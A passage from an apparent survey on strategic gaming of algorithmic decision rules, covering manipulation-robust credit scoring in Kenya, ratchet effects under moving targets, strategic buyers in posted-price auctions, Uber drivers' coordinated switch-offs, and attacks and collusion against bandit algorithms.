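Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%. Björkegren and colleagues report a 9.3% increase for the robust rule, but that figure compares the disclosed robust rule with the secret standard rule, so it measures what a principal would lose by switching from the usual practice to a disclosed robust rule. The robust rule's error was about 11% higher when disclosed than when secret. Among disclosed rules, the robust one had an 11% smaller error than the standard one, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.021). For income alone the advantage was 5%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.495).

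These percentages have changed between versions of the study. The 2020 paper gave 23% and about 8%, while *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) gave 17% and 6%. The *American Economic Review* has since accepted the paper and includes it in its *Forthcoming Articles* list. The August 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) contains the same four errors as the 2025 manuscript, so the figures of 23% and 9.3% are unchanged.

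The appendix also gives reasons for caution. The researchers chose target traits partly because the two rules differed enough on them, which probably favours the robust rule. Some participants had also been paid in first-phase weeks for the same behaviours that a later rule used. Without those participants, the disclosed robust rule still beats the disclosed standard rule by 12%. But the standard rule's error is then $5.12 when secret and $4.68 when disclosed, so disclosure no longer increases the error. The secret figure is imprecise, with a standard error of $0.45. Even so, the evidence that robust rules outperform standard ones when disclosed is firmer than the evidence on how much disclosure increases error.

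The stakes were also small, and phone use was a weak predictor of income to begin with, explaining under 3% of the variation. The behavioural model was better at ranking rules than at predicting the size of their errors. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, far above the actual $4.64.

### Secrecy against disclosure

The experiment shows why companies like to keep their rules secret. When participants couldn't see the rule, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they could. Without seeing the rule, someone trying to look like a high earner has no obvious reason to send fewer texts. Secrecy can also discourage gaming among people who dislike risk, since they would certainly spend the effort but might gain nothing.

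Hardt and colleagues nevertheless call secrecy "not a robust solution". Rules leak, and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions, as the swindler with the SIM cards did. A company that relies on secrecy may discover the problem only through its losses. Many companies combine secrecy with repeated retraining, but they learn about each new trick only after it has led to bad decisions. Secrecy also conflicts with people's interest in knowing how decisions about them are made. The European Union's data protection law requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

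However, disclosing a rule can be expensive if it wasn't designed to be public. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of Colombia by Camacho and Conover, which found that after local officials learned the formula for welfare eligibility, manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) warns that a robust rule may not work if it is kept secret, because people respond to the rule they imagine, while the principal has designed for people who respond to the real one. Suppose the school sets the bar at 149 books but tells nobody, and families guess 100. Families with 51 to 99 books buy more but are still rejected. Families with 100 to 148 think they already have enough and buy nothing, so the school rejects them too, even though it chose that bar in order to admit them.

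The Kenyan robust rule was milder than the standard one and worked about as well when both were secret. It was also more accurate in secret than in the open, so accuracy alone doesn't favour disclosure. The better arguments for disclosure are that people can understand and contest decisions about them, and that a leak does less damage to a rule designed to be public.

### When the response helps

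People's responses to a known rule can make its predictions more accurate. Suppose a programme is meant to identify people who are good with technology, but everyone naturally sends the same number of texts. The number of texts then doesn't predict skill, so a regression gives it no weight. Now suppose the programme pays 2 for each extra text. If a skilled person has a manipulation cost of 0.5 and an unskilled person can't change how many texts they send, the skilled person sends 2/0.5 = 4 more texts and receives 8 more than the unskilled person. If 8 is also the right difference between their payments, the number of texts now predicts the right payments perfectly.

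The economist Michael Spence described this as *signalling* in 1973. In his job-market example, education can reveal ability even if it teaches nothing, as long as able people find it easier to get. Such a response is hardly gaming if the principal was counting on it, though it still takes effort. In this case the skilled spend half of their extra payment on sending texts.

The robust formula can exploit signalling by putting *more* weight on an easily gamed behaviour if the people the principal wants to reward can change it most easily. But the principal needs training data on who those people are. In Kenya, the researchers could link gaming ability only to participants' own ratings of their technical skill. Those who rated themselves as skilled found gaming just 9% easier on average, and most of the variation in gaming ability remained noise.

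In other cases, people respond to a rule by really improving. Pupils who study for an exam gain the knowledge it is supposed to measure. The robust formula does not account for this improvement, because y, the right decision about a person, stays the same whatever she does. It may therefore give a behaviour less weight precisely because people can easily improve it. Björkegren and colleagues point to work by Kleinberg and Raghavan and by Milli and colleagues on rules that use only behaviours with a causal effect on the outcome. Such rules reward useful effort but can predict less well. A lender who scored applicants only on whether they pay bills on time would encourage a good habit, but would learn little about applicants who have never had a bill.

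### Estimating the costs and finding the rule

A principal can't tell from ordinary data how hard each behaviour is to manipulate. In the Kenyan data, average battery level was among the best predictors and also among the easiest to change. Excluding easily manipulated behaviours sometimes made the predicted results worse, because it also removed useful information. Measuring how hard behaviours are to manipulate took months of randomised payments, and the estimates can go out of date if call prices fall or somebody publishes a guide to beating the score.

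Rough estimates of the costs of gaming may be enough to design a robust rule. Björkegren and colleagues asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to guess how Kenyans would respond to various payments. The costs implied by these guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, a robust rule for income based on the guesses still achieved about four fifths of the improvement that the measured costs gave, but a rule for intelligence gained nothing. Hardt and colleagues found similar results with review spam from the Brazilian social network Apontador. Their method beat a standard classifier even when the assumed costs were wrong and there was little gaming. The study used real reviews but had to model how spammers would react.

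Even a principal who knows all the costs may be unable to compute the best rule. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for *separable* costs, where each state is assigned a number and the cost of moving between two states is the difference between their numbers. Buying books is an example. For costs in general, even ones that behave like ordinary distances, they proved that getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that every known method that solves all cases takes impractically long on large problems. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still describes the global optimum as intractable. Considering only linear rules doesn't remove the difficulty. *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* proves that for any non-linear rule some linear rule offers the principal at least as good a guarantee, but also that finding the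 best linear rule is generally NP-hard.

These results concern the hardest cases, and a principal can often make her own case easier. The Kenyan researchers allowed each rule at most three behaviours, partly so that participants could read it on a small screen, and then tried every combination. After the experiment, they found that their search for the cost estimates had stopped at a local optimum. The error mattered little because the typical robust rule they had used was still expected to deliver 90% of the improvement available from the corrected one.

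## Holding back when targets and prices adjust to past behaviour

When a principal uses past behaviour to set the next target or price, people can have a reason to look worse than they are, whereas a lender's fixed, published scoring rule gives customers a reason to look better. The ratchet effect arose this way at the support desk, where a worker who could have reached an average rating of 4.8 let it sit at 4.5. Similarly, buyers can act as if they would pay less when a seller learns prices from their behaviour, and drivers can act as if they need higher pay when an app learns what they will accept.

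### How a rate cut makes slow work pay

Suppose a worker can make 14 units a week and her employer pays her 1 per unit. If he ever sees her make 14, he decides that the rate is too generous and cuts it to 0.60 for good. If he sees 10, he leaves it alone. Her total pay depends on how long the job lasts:

| Length of job | Always makes 14 | Always makes 10 | Makes 10 until the last week, then 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
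| 2 weeks | 22.4 | 20 | 24 |
| 3 weeks | 30.8 | 30 | 34 |
| 4 weeks | 39.2 | 40 | 44 |

Compared with always making 10, full output earns her an extra 4 in the first week but 1.6 less in every later week, so she is ahead after three weeks and behind after four. If she knows when the job ends, she does best by holding back until the final week, when she no longer has a future rate to protect. That gives her a reason to hold back even in a two-week job. These figures ignore effort, and counting it would make slow work even more attractive.

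Whether she gains by holding back also depends on her patience. Suppose the job has no end date and she values each week's pay at a fraction δ of the previous week's. She gains if 1.6 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) is more than 4, which means δ must be above about 0.71. The fraction can also stand for the chance that she still has the job next week, so a worker who expects to leave soon has little reason to hold back.

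The economist Martin Weitzman analysed a smoother version in 1980. Suppose a manager earns a bonus of b for each unit above her target, and each year the target moves a fraction λ of the way towards her latest output. One more unit this year earns her b now, but it raises her next target by λ, the one after by λ(1 − λ), and so on. If she discounts future pay at an interest rate r, her net gain from the extra unit is

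b × r / (r + λ)

With r at 10% and λ at one half, she keeps a sixth of the stated bonus. If she doesn't discount, she keeps nothing, because higher later targets eventually cancel the whole gain.

Weitzman took the adjustment rule as given. In 1988, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole asked what happens when the principal chooses new terms each period and can't commit to them in advance. In such models, able workers typically imitate less able ones, so output no longer reveals who is able (Cardella and Depew, 2016, *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*).

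The employer also loses when a worker holds back. If each unit is worth 1.50 to him, his weekly profit from her is 5, and it would be 7 if he could convince her that the rate would stay at 1. But once he has seen her make 14 units, cutting the rate would raise his weekly profit to 12.60 as long as she kept up her output, so she has good reason to doubt a promise not to cut it.

### Testing workers' responses

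The history of piecework has many stories of workers holding back. Cardella and Depew retell one from 1931 about a man fitting brass plates in a woodworking plant, who found he could easily beat the usual number. His colleagues warned him that if the boss noticed, everyone would have to match him and the piece rate would fall. Such stories are hard to check because an outsider doesn't know how much the workers could have produced.

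Cardella and Depew avoided this problem by measuring ability in one group and how much people held back in others. They paid students and other participants at a Texas university to stuff and seal fundraising letters for two ten-minute periods. The control group earned 20 cents per letter throughout. In the other groups, the rate could fall to 10 cents in the second period, depending on whether output in the first exceeded 29 letters. About three quarters of the control group completed more than 29 letters.

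In one condition, each worker's own output determined her rate. In another, all seven workers in a group had their rate cut if at least four of them exceeded 29. A third condition used the same group rule but let the seven talk privately for three minutes first.

| What decided the second-period rate | Participants | Average letters, first period | Share making 29 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed rate) | 42 | 34.6 | 24% |
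| Own output | 45 | 29.4 | 71% |
| Group output | 42 | 33.5 | 29% |
| Group output, after talking | 49 | 31.7 | 53% |

Workers held back when their own output set their rate. They mostly didn't when the group's output set it, since each could work at full speed and hope that the others would slow down. Letting these workers talk to each other brought back much of the effect, even though privacy screens hid who kept to any agreement. The fall in average output after talking could be chance (p = 0.093), but 37% of the workers who talked made exactly 28 or 29 letters, compared with 2% of the control group.

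Workers who held back also seem to have got less practice. In the second period the control group averaged 44.6 letters, while workers judged on their own output averaged 39.8. Lower pay could have explained the gap, since some of the workers judged on their own output were now earning only 10 cents. Cardella and Depew therefore ran another group of 51 in which everyone dropped to 10 cents regardless of output, and it still averaged 43.6. They conclude that reduced learning lowered later output by at least 9%, although some workers may have just kept to their earlier, slower pace.

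Workers in the experiment knew exactly where the threshold was, whereas factory workers have to guess. Earlier experiments that Cardella and Depew review were more stylised and had mixed results. Chaudhuri found little holding back in 1998, but the participants playing principals seldom raised quotas after high output, so workers had little reason to hold back. Cooper and colleagues found a clear effect in 1999 among both students and managers of Chinese firms. In a field experiment at a tree-planting firm, Bellemare and Shearer found that workers planted less during a trial period when low output could earn them a higher rate later.

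Charness, Kuhn and Villeval's *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* tested whether a labour market would protect able workers from being charged more after producing more. Each worker chose high or low output, and the firm then chose a high or low fee for the next period. Without competition, many able workers chose low output in the first period to avoid the higher fee. Competition nearly eliminated this behaviour, whether market conditions favoured the firms or the workers. A worker with other offers risks less by revealing her ability, because a firm that exploits it may lose her.

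### When a higher target is not a harder one

Evidence that targets rise after good performance does not by itself show that people have a reason to hold back. Suppose a manager expects to sell 100 units against a target of 100, but finds a new market and sells 110. She now expects to sell 115 next year. If her boss raises the target to 108, the target is higher but easier to meet, and she has no reason to wish she had sold less.

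Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024), in *The Ratchet Effect*, used a model to show that the tests in earlier research could indicate a ratchet effect where there was none. They proposed measuring how past performance changes the perceived difficulty of the next target. Using nine annual surveys of high-level managers and executives from 2011 to 2019, they found that targets rose after good performance. But managers who had performed well found their next targets easier on average, so Matějka and colleagues rejected the ratchet hypothesis for this group.

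The pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible, and where successful managers knew more about their future performance than their bosses did. This suggests that companies may deliberately let managers who reveal good news keep some of the gains. The result relies on managers' own judgements of difficulty. It doesn't contradict the experiments, in which the rate cut was certain and clearly made workers worse off.

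### Teaching a seller to charge less

Online advertising offers a similar opportunity to buyers. Sometimes only one advertiser bids for a slot on a web page, so the seller's minimum price determines what the slot earns. The same advertiser may want thousands of slots a day, and the seller can learn from each response.

Suppose every slot is worth $1 to the buyer. The seller knows only that her value is between $0 and $1, so he first asks for the midpoint, $0.50, and then keeps halving the range according to her answers. If she accepts every price below her value, the price rises to $0.75, then $0.875, and soon approaches $1. Over 100 slots she pays about $99. If she rejects the first offer and answers honestly from then on, the seller concludes that her value is below $0.50 and never asks for more than that. She gets the other 99 slots for about $49. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price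 Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2014) points out that a single lie can mislead such a seller.

More cautious learning algorithms can also fail. Setting prices this way is a *bandit* problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the reward of the one it picked. The usual measure of failure is *regret*, the reward lost compared with always picking the best option. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) shows why low regret does not guarantee good revenue when the buyer is strategic. If the buyer rejects every price above 10 cents, the best fixed price in hindsight is 10 cents. A good algorithm finds that price quickly and has low regret, but the seller loses about 90% of the revenue an honest buyer would have brought.

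Amin and colleagues therefore defined *strategic regret*, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer. If her value is always v and there are T rounds, this is

strategic regret = T × v − revenue

In the halving example, it is about $1 if she is honest and $51 if she lies once.

A seller can do less about this when the buyer is more patient. If she values each round at a fraction γ of the one before, her effective horizon is 1 + γ + γ² + …, up to the last round. At γ = 0.9 this is about ten rounds, even in a very long game. Amin and colleagues proved that any pricing algorithm's worst-case strategic regret grows at least in proportion to this horizon. If she doesn't discount, her horizon is the whole game, and the seller can lose a fixed share of his potential revenue however long he keeps learning.

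But advertisers are often impatient. An advertisement for a film is nearly worthless long after the release, and someone who looked at a product yesterday may have lost interest by next week. For such buyers, Amin and colleagues suggest starting at the highest possible price, lowering it slightly after each rejection, and never raising it. The buyer has to turn down many slots before the price becomes attractive. With suitable price steps, strategic regret grows at most in proportion to the buyer's horizon times √T, so the seller's average loss per round shrinks as the game gets longer.

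### Repeating the offer or delaying the lesson

Mohri and Muñoz Medina showed that this slow descent needlessly loses revenue of order √T, even against an honest buyer. They propose a faster search in which the seller penalises each rejection by repeating the refused price for several rounds before moving on.

If the halving example has no end date and each slot is worth 80% of the one before to the buyer, honesty gives her a total surplus worth $0.83 today. A single lie at the start is worth $2.33 if the seller lowers his price immediately, but only $0.76 if she has to refuse the first offer six times. The seller therefore has to require at least six refusals to make this lie unprofitable. Repeating the price also penalises honest buyers who can't afford it, and the seller makes no sales to them during those rounds.

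*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) uses delay in a much broader setting. A principal repeatedly asks an agent to report private information, without seeing the agent's actions or knowing what the agent wants. Delaying a report's effect on the rules makes a lie less valuable to an agent who discounts the future. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a gain 44 rounds away is worth less than 1% of the same gain today. The delay, combined with a method for estimating the agent's preferences, keeps the principal's strategic regret over T rounds to about √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

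The more patient agents are, the longer the delay has to be. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a gain has to be about 460 rounds away before its value falls below 1% of what it would be worth immediately, and the principal would be using old information all that time. Delay gives no protection against an agent who values the future as much as the present.

*Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions* (2018) shows that when a seller and a strategic buyer are equally patient, changing prices in response to the buyer's choices earns the seller no more than the best constant price. The seller can gain from changing prices if one side is more patient than the other.

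### Switching off the app to raise the fare

Uber's surge pricing raises prices in areas where passengers outnumber available drivers. Drivers can exploit this by making themselves unavailable. In research described by the University of Warwick in August 2017, Mareike Möhlmann, Ola Henfridsson and Lior Zalmanson interviewed drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 posts from an online drivers' forum. They found drivers organising mass switch-offs. One wrote, "Guys stay logged off until surge."

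Individual drivers also trained the app not to offer them certain rides. One driver who disliked UberPOOL, in which several passengers share a ride, reported that the requests stopped after he ignored them for two or three days. *Hands on the Wheel* (Mohlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) describes drivers guessing how the system works, resisting it, gaming it and switching to other platforms.

Two years later, *Lyft says drivers tampering with surge pricing could be booted* (Youn and Theodorou, 2019) described a more precise routine among drivers at Reagan National Airport near Washington. The drivers said they all turned off their apps five minutes before a plane landed and turned them back on when the surge reached $10, $12 or sometimes $19. Uber replied that the behaviour was neither widespread nor permitted, and that it had technical safeguards against it.

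This evidence shows that some drivers coordinated, but the researchers did not measure whether this affected prices, or by how much. A planeload of passengers would raise demand at the airport even if every driver stayed online. Zalmanson said that only Uber could detect the practice with near certainty.

The tactic requires much less patience than holding back at work because the higher price arrives within minutes, but it does require cooperation. One driver logging off barely changes supply, and any driver who stays online while the others log off can take the available fares. The workers in Cardella and Depew's study faced a similar temptation under the group rule, and three minutes of conversation restored much of the holding back.

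### Pay that may learn from refusals

A driver who accepts every trip may reveal that she would work for less. In a preliminary draft, *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, Kala (2026) looks for signs that Uber uses this information. The draft covers 1.9 million trips by 647 American drivers between January 2021 and June 2025. In 2022 Uber replaced fixed rates per mile and minute with algorithmic pay offers in some markets but not others. Kala compares how pay changed in the two groups of markets, allowing for trip length, location and time.

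In the main estimate, the switch reduced base pay by $1.27 per trip for a driver who rejected no offers. The reduction was 11 cents smaller for every additional 10 percentage points of offers rejected. At the average rejection rate of 26%, the reduction was about $1, or 6% of average base pay. Passenger fares and drivers' waiting times also fell.

Neither the $1.27 nor the difference between drivers is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Kala's estimate of a single effect for all drivers is $0.76, with a standard error of $0.63, which is compatible with no effect. Another method gives $0.69, while the draft's conclusion gives $2.41.

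The difference between drivers could also come from the drivers' own choices. The new system showed them the fare and destination before they accepted, so selective drivers could pick better-paid trips even if Uber offered everyone the same pay. Kala can't rule this out directly because the data don't include rejected offers. The data also record each driver's rejection rate only over her latest three months of driving, which for many drivers came after the switch. Responding to earlier research by the legal scholar Veena Dubal, Uber said that it doesn't personalise fares to drivers or consider their acceptance rates when calculating fares (Michigan Public, 2023).

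Kala's two-period model shows how drivers could respond if Uber did base pay on their past choices. Suppose a passenger pays $20 for a trip, and the least a driver will accept is either $8 or $14. Uber doesn't know which. Most drivers need only $8. Uber makes an offer in the first period, then offers $8 in the second period to drivers who accepted and $14 to those who refused.

If drivers think only about today, Uber can separate the two kinds of driver by offering $8. But a low-cost driver who thinks ahead could refuse and gain $6 next period. If she values next period's money at 90% of today's, she will accept only a first offer of at least $8 + 0.9 × $6 = $13.40. So in this model the possibility of strategic refusal raises pay even if low-cost drivers never actually refuse.

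### Listeners who train their recommendations

Users of music and video services face an adaptive rule too, because what they click on affects what they see next. Someone might skip a song she enjoys to keep the service from playing too many like it.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested for such behaviour with their own music player. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Half had learned at the start that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, while the rest believed the study was about the general population's taste. Everyone listened for two five-minute sessions. Before the second, the researchers told one third that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, told another third that it would pay more attention to listening time, and gave the rest no such information. The player chose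 all the songs in these sessions at random, so differences in behaviour couldn't come from differences in what the algorithm played.

Participants who believed that likes and dislikes mattered most used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who believed that listening time mattered most. Expecting personal recommendations also led people to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skip 3.0 more songs within five seconds, and make 6.9 more clicks on other controls such as pause.

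Participants may have been trying to please the researchers, but this can't easily explain why those told about listening time gave fewer likes and dislikes than those told nothing, since the instructions never mentioned the other controls. However, information about the algorithm had much the same effect whether or not people expected recommendations. If people had been responding purely to future rewards, those who expected recommendations should have responded more strongly. Habits from other music services may account for some of the behaviour.

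In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they did such things on real platforms. Some browsed in private mode or kept separate accounts for different moods. Whether this counts as gaming is debatable, since a platform that wants to recommend music people enjoy may benefit from clearer signals. But the clicks can mislead a platform that treats each one as a plain response to a song. When users' ratings train an AI model that other people also use, however, steering the model changes what everyone gets.

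### Reducing the reward for holding back

The principal can address this most directly by committing to future terms. If the worker in the first example knows that her rate will stay at 1, she has no reason to make fewer than 14 units. But the employer must keep paying a rate that may turn out to be too high, and he can often evade the promise. Cardella and Depew note that firms have moved workers to new jobs with new rates, reclassified existing jobs and brought in new workers at lower pay. A promise therefore needs to cover more than the rate for one named job.

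*Delay* is a limited form of commitment. If the employer reviews the rate only after ten weeks, and considers output from all ten, holding back costs the worker 40 before the review. It then saves her 1.60 a week, so she needs another 25 weeks to break even. This may be enough to discourage holding back where people change jobs often. The drawback is that the employer keeps a bad rate for longer.

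*Relative targets* make a person's next target depend mainly on how others perform. If the employer uses the average output of 20 workers, a worker who produces four extra units raises that average by only 0.2. IESE's *The Tao of target setting* (2015) describes research by Carmen Aranda, Javier Arellano and Tony Dávila on 376 similar branches of a travel company over five years. They recommend raising targets when branches improve together, for instance because of new technology, and being more cautious when one branch has an exceptional year through extra effort that its staff can't sustain. The study was not a randomised experiment, so it is weaker evidence than Cardella and Depew's comparison of individual and group rules. Relative targets also work less well if the people being compared can agree to slow down, and Uber's drivers coordinated through a public forum.

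*Competition* works by letting people leave for a rival. If a rival would pay the worker at least 0.72 per unit, she could show her full ability, leave after the cut and still earn more than 10 a week. This requires a rival willing to pay for that ability and a switching cost that isn't too high. But competition doesn't remove the gains from restricting supply together. Möhlmann and colleagues found that most drivers also worked for rival apps, and the airport drivers described turning off both Uber and Lyft. Competition can also create new reasons to game a signal when an algorithm divides work among rivals according to their past results.

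## Gaming bandit algorithms that allocate by observed reward

Recommendation services, advertising systems and online marketplaces often use bandit algorithms to divide business among rivals. These algorithms send more business to whoever has produced good results so far, which gives sellers, creators and contractors a reason to manipulate the results that the algorithm receives. A worker who holds back under a moving target is protecting her own future terms, but these rivals also have to consider how often the algorithm will choose someone else.

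### How bandit algorithms choose

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) sets out the basic bandit problem, which the seller learning prices also faced. In each of T rounds, an algorithm picks one of K options, known as arms, and each arm's rewards vary randomly around a fixed average. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look identical but pay out differently. The algorithm gets reward data only from the arms it picks, so it has to balance *exploring*, which means trying arms it has little data on, with *exploiting*, which means picking the arm that looks best so far.

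Regret, the loss compared with always picking the best arm, comes from picking worse ones. If arm i pays Δᵢ less than the best arm on average, and the algorithm picks it nᵢ times, then

regret = the sum of Δᵢ × nᵢ over all the worse arms

Suppose a marketplace shows each of its million visitors one of two sellers. Customer satisfaction averages 0.8 with the better seller and 0.7 with the weaker one. Choosing at random would send half the visitors to the weaker seller, for a regret of 500,000 × 0.1 = 50,000. A good algorithm's regret grows only with √T or the logarithm of T, where T is the number of visitors, so the loss per visitor shrinks towards zero as T grows.

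The simplest common method, *ε-greedy*, picks a random arm with probability ε and otherwise picks the arm with the highest average reward so far. Usually ε shrinks over time.

*UCB* (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average reward and picks the arm with the highest total. One standard bonus is 3σ√(ln T / n), where σ measures the noise in the rewards, T is the number of rounds and n is the number of times the algorithm has picked that arm. With σ = 0.1 and a million rounds, the bonus is about 1.1 after one pick, 0.11 after 100 and 0.01 after 10,000.

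*Thompson sampling* draws a random number for each arm from a bell curve centred on the arm's average reward and picks the arm with the highest draw. Each arm's curve narrows as the algorithm gathers more results from that arm.

*EXP3* allows an arm's average reward to change over time. It keeps a weight for each arm and picks arms at random, roughly in proportion to their weights. After each pick, it divides the reward by the probability of picking that arm, to make up for arms it rarely tries, and multiplies the arm's weight by an exponential of the result. Its regret over T rounds is of order √T even if an adversary chose the rewards in advance.

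### Buying better ratings

Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, study arms that want as many picks as possible and can alter their own rewards. A restaurant might give some diners a free dish, for example, to earn better reviews than its normal service deserves. Each arm has a fixed budget B for all its alterations together. Under UCB, the expected number of times the algorithm picks a worse arm is at most

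max{3B/Δ, 81σ² ln T / Δ²} + 3

Suppose the weaker seller in the marketplace has a budget of 50, which is enough to raise 50 ratings by a full point each. The gap is 0.1, the noise is 0.1 and there are a million visitors. The bound's first term is 1,500 and its second is about 1,119, so UCB shows this seller to at most about 1,503 visitors, with a regret of about 150. With no budget, the bound would be about 1,122 visitors.

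The budget buys so little because UCB averages each seller's results. A total boost of B, spread over n picks, raises the average by only B/n. A boost of 50 adds 0.5 after 100 picks, 0.1 after 500 and 0.01 after 5,000. If we ignore luck, the weaker seller stops winning once the boost and the uncertainty bonus together fall to about 0.1, which happens after about 800 picks, compared with about 120 without the boost. The money therefore brings in more than six times as many visitors, but still under 0.1% of all visitors.

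Feng and colleagues prove that under UCB, an arm does best by spending its whole budget the first time the algorithm picks it, whatever the other arms do. This holds even though early spending attracts many picks at once, which dilutes the boost while rivals still have large uncertainty bonuses. If ratings have a ceiling, such as five stars, the best strategy is to raise every rating to the ceiling until the budget runs out.

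With several arms, regret is of order max(B, K ln T), where B is now the worse arms' total budget. For UCB, no better bound is possible even when every arm plays its best strategy. The same upper bound holds for ε-greedy and Thompson sampling, although nobody has shown that spending the whole budget at once is the best strategy against them. In simulations with three arms over 10,000 rounds, regret rose roughly in line with the total budget, and Thompson sampling did better than UCB and ε-greedy.

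All this assumes the budget is small compared with the number of rounds. A seller who adds slightly more than 0.1 to every rating can stay ahead indefinitely, which takes a total boost of just over 100,000 for a million visitors. Sales can fund this if each visitor brings in more profit than the boost costs. This can't happen in the model, because the budget is fixed in advance.

### Lowering a rival's ratings

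Sabotage can take far less effort than self-promotion. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) consider an outsider who can change any reward before it reaches the algorithm. The outsider wants the algorithm to pick a particular inferior arm almost every time.

Suppose the attacker subtracts 0.2 from every rating of the better seller, lowering its observed average to 0.6. UCB then ranks that seller as worse and, by the bound above, picks it at most about 1,122 times. The attacker needs to change ratings only in those rounds, so the changes total at most about 224. Adding 0.2 to the weaker seller's ratings would also reverse the ranking, but the attacker would have to do it for nearly every visitor, and the changes would total about 200,000.

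This calculation assumes that the attacker knows both averages. Jun and colleagues show that an attacker can estimate them during the attack and still redirect ε-greedy or UCB, while the total change made to the rewards grows only with the logarithm of T.

The robustness result of Feng and colleagues doesn't cover such attacks because it assumes that nobody can lower the best arm's rewards. On a marketplace, a seller might lower a rival's rewards by posting false one-star reviews. This is gaming rather than an outside attack, since the ratings determine how much business the seller gets, but it exploits the same weakness.

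### Contractors who share the work and deliver nothing

*Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) models arms that can withhold rewards. When the algorithm picks an arm, the arm privately receives some value, passes part of it to the principal and keeps the rest, much as a contractor might cut corners on a job and keep the savings.

Suppose a client uses EXP3 to choose between two contractors, who can produce work worth 1 and 0.8 per job. If they compete, the better one delivers slightly more than 0.8, wins almost every job and keeps about 0.2 per round, while the other gets nothing. If both deliver nothing, their observed rewards are equal, so EXP3 picks each about half the time. They then keep an average of 0.5 and 0.4 per round, which is more than either gets by competing.

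The client gets almost nothing, yet its regret is close to zero, because hiring any one contractor every time would also have produced nothing. A buyer who rejects every high price exploits the same weakness in a seller's pricing algorithm.

The algorithm's low regret helps enforce the arrangement by limiting what either contractor could gain by delivering a little and taking all the work. Suppose both can produce work worth 1 per job and can see what the other delivers. Each delivers nothing until the other delivers something, and from then on delivers full value every time. Once one of them defects, a low-regret algorithm must do nearly as well as it would by always hiring the other, who now delivers 1 per job. The defector can therefore gain at most the algorithm's regret bound plus one job's value, which is negligible over many jobs.

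Contractors can collude even if they see only who gets each job. In Braverman and colleagues' scheme, a contractor who has fallen behind and is less likely to get the next job delivers a small amount, and the other delivers nothing. This steers a low-regret algorithm back towards an even split. If the split still becomes too uneven, the contractor who is behind starts delivering full value. With a million rounds and a regret bound of √(T ln T), the small amount is about 0.06 per job. The client then collects at most about 61,000, whereas competition would have brought in about 800,000.

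An even split is harder to sustain among many arms. With ten contractors, the one who can produce 1 would keep only 0.1 per round on average by sharing, but could keep about 0.2 by outperforming a rival who can produce 0.8. The proof for K arms, when K is more than two, therefore requires the best arm's lead over the next to be at most 1/K of its own value. The proof also shows only that there is an approximate equilibrium that is bad for the client, in which no arm could gain much by changing its strategy alone. In the model, the arms know one another's abilities and the client's algorithm, so real contractors without that knowledge might not find this equilibrium. Braverman and colleagues leave open whether low-regret algorithms also have equilibria that are good for the client.

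### Making the best arm match the second-best

Braverman and colleagues also describe a mechanism that prevents this collusion. It is based on second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

1. The client hires each contractor once and treats the value delivered as a claim about that contractor's average.
2. The client tells the contractor with the highest claim what the second-highest claim was.
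3. That contractor gets nearly all the remaining jobs, but must deliver exactly the second-highest claim each time. The client stops hiring a contractor who fails to do so.
4. At the end, every contractor gets a few jobs on which they can keep everything. A higher claim earns more of these jobs.

In the example, the better contractor delivers 0.8 per job and keeps 0.2. The winner's own claim doesn't affect how much they must deliver. Exaggerating could win a contractor unprofitable jobs, and understating could lose them profitable ones.

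The final jobs give even a contractor who expects to lose a reason to be honest. Claiming w reduces the contractor's first-round earnings by w, because the contractor has to deliver that amount. In return, the contractor gets a number of final jobs equal to a constant plus ln w, each worth the contractor's true average μ. The part of total earnings that depends on w is therefore μ ln w − w. Its slope is μ/w − 1, which is zero at w = μ, so an honest claim maximizes earnings.

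The client's revenue is close to T times the second-best average, and no mechanism can guarantee more in the worst case. The mechanism requires contractors to know their own averages. It also fails if their abilities change, because all the learning happens at the start.

It also assumes that an arm can deliver more in a round than it received. Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet (2025) drop this assumption in *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting*. In their example, an e-commerce platform can hide a sale from an advertiser but can't invent one. Without the assumption, the earlier approach loses an extra amount of order T^(2/3). Their mechanism tries all the arms in turn, drops those that report clearly worse results, and pays bonuses at the end. An arm that hides rewards gets dropped sooner, so a smaller bonus is enough to make honesty the best strategy. The shortfall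 from the second-best average is at most of order √(KT log T), or log T when the arms clearly differ.

### Honest bids and their cost

In search advertising, the platform has to learn how often people click on each advertisement, while the advertisers know how much a click is worth to them. *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins, 2008) examines how much performance the platform loses by making honest bids the best choice whatever clicks occur. To charge the right price, the platform would need to know how many clicks an advertiser would have received after a different bid, but it never sees clicks on advertisements it didn't show.

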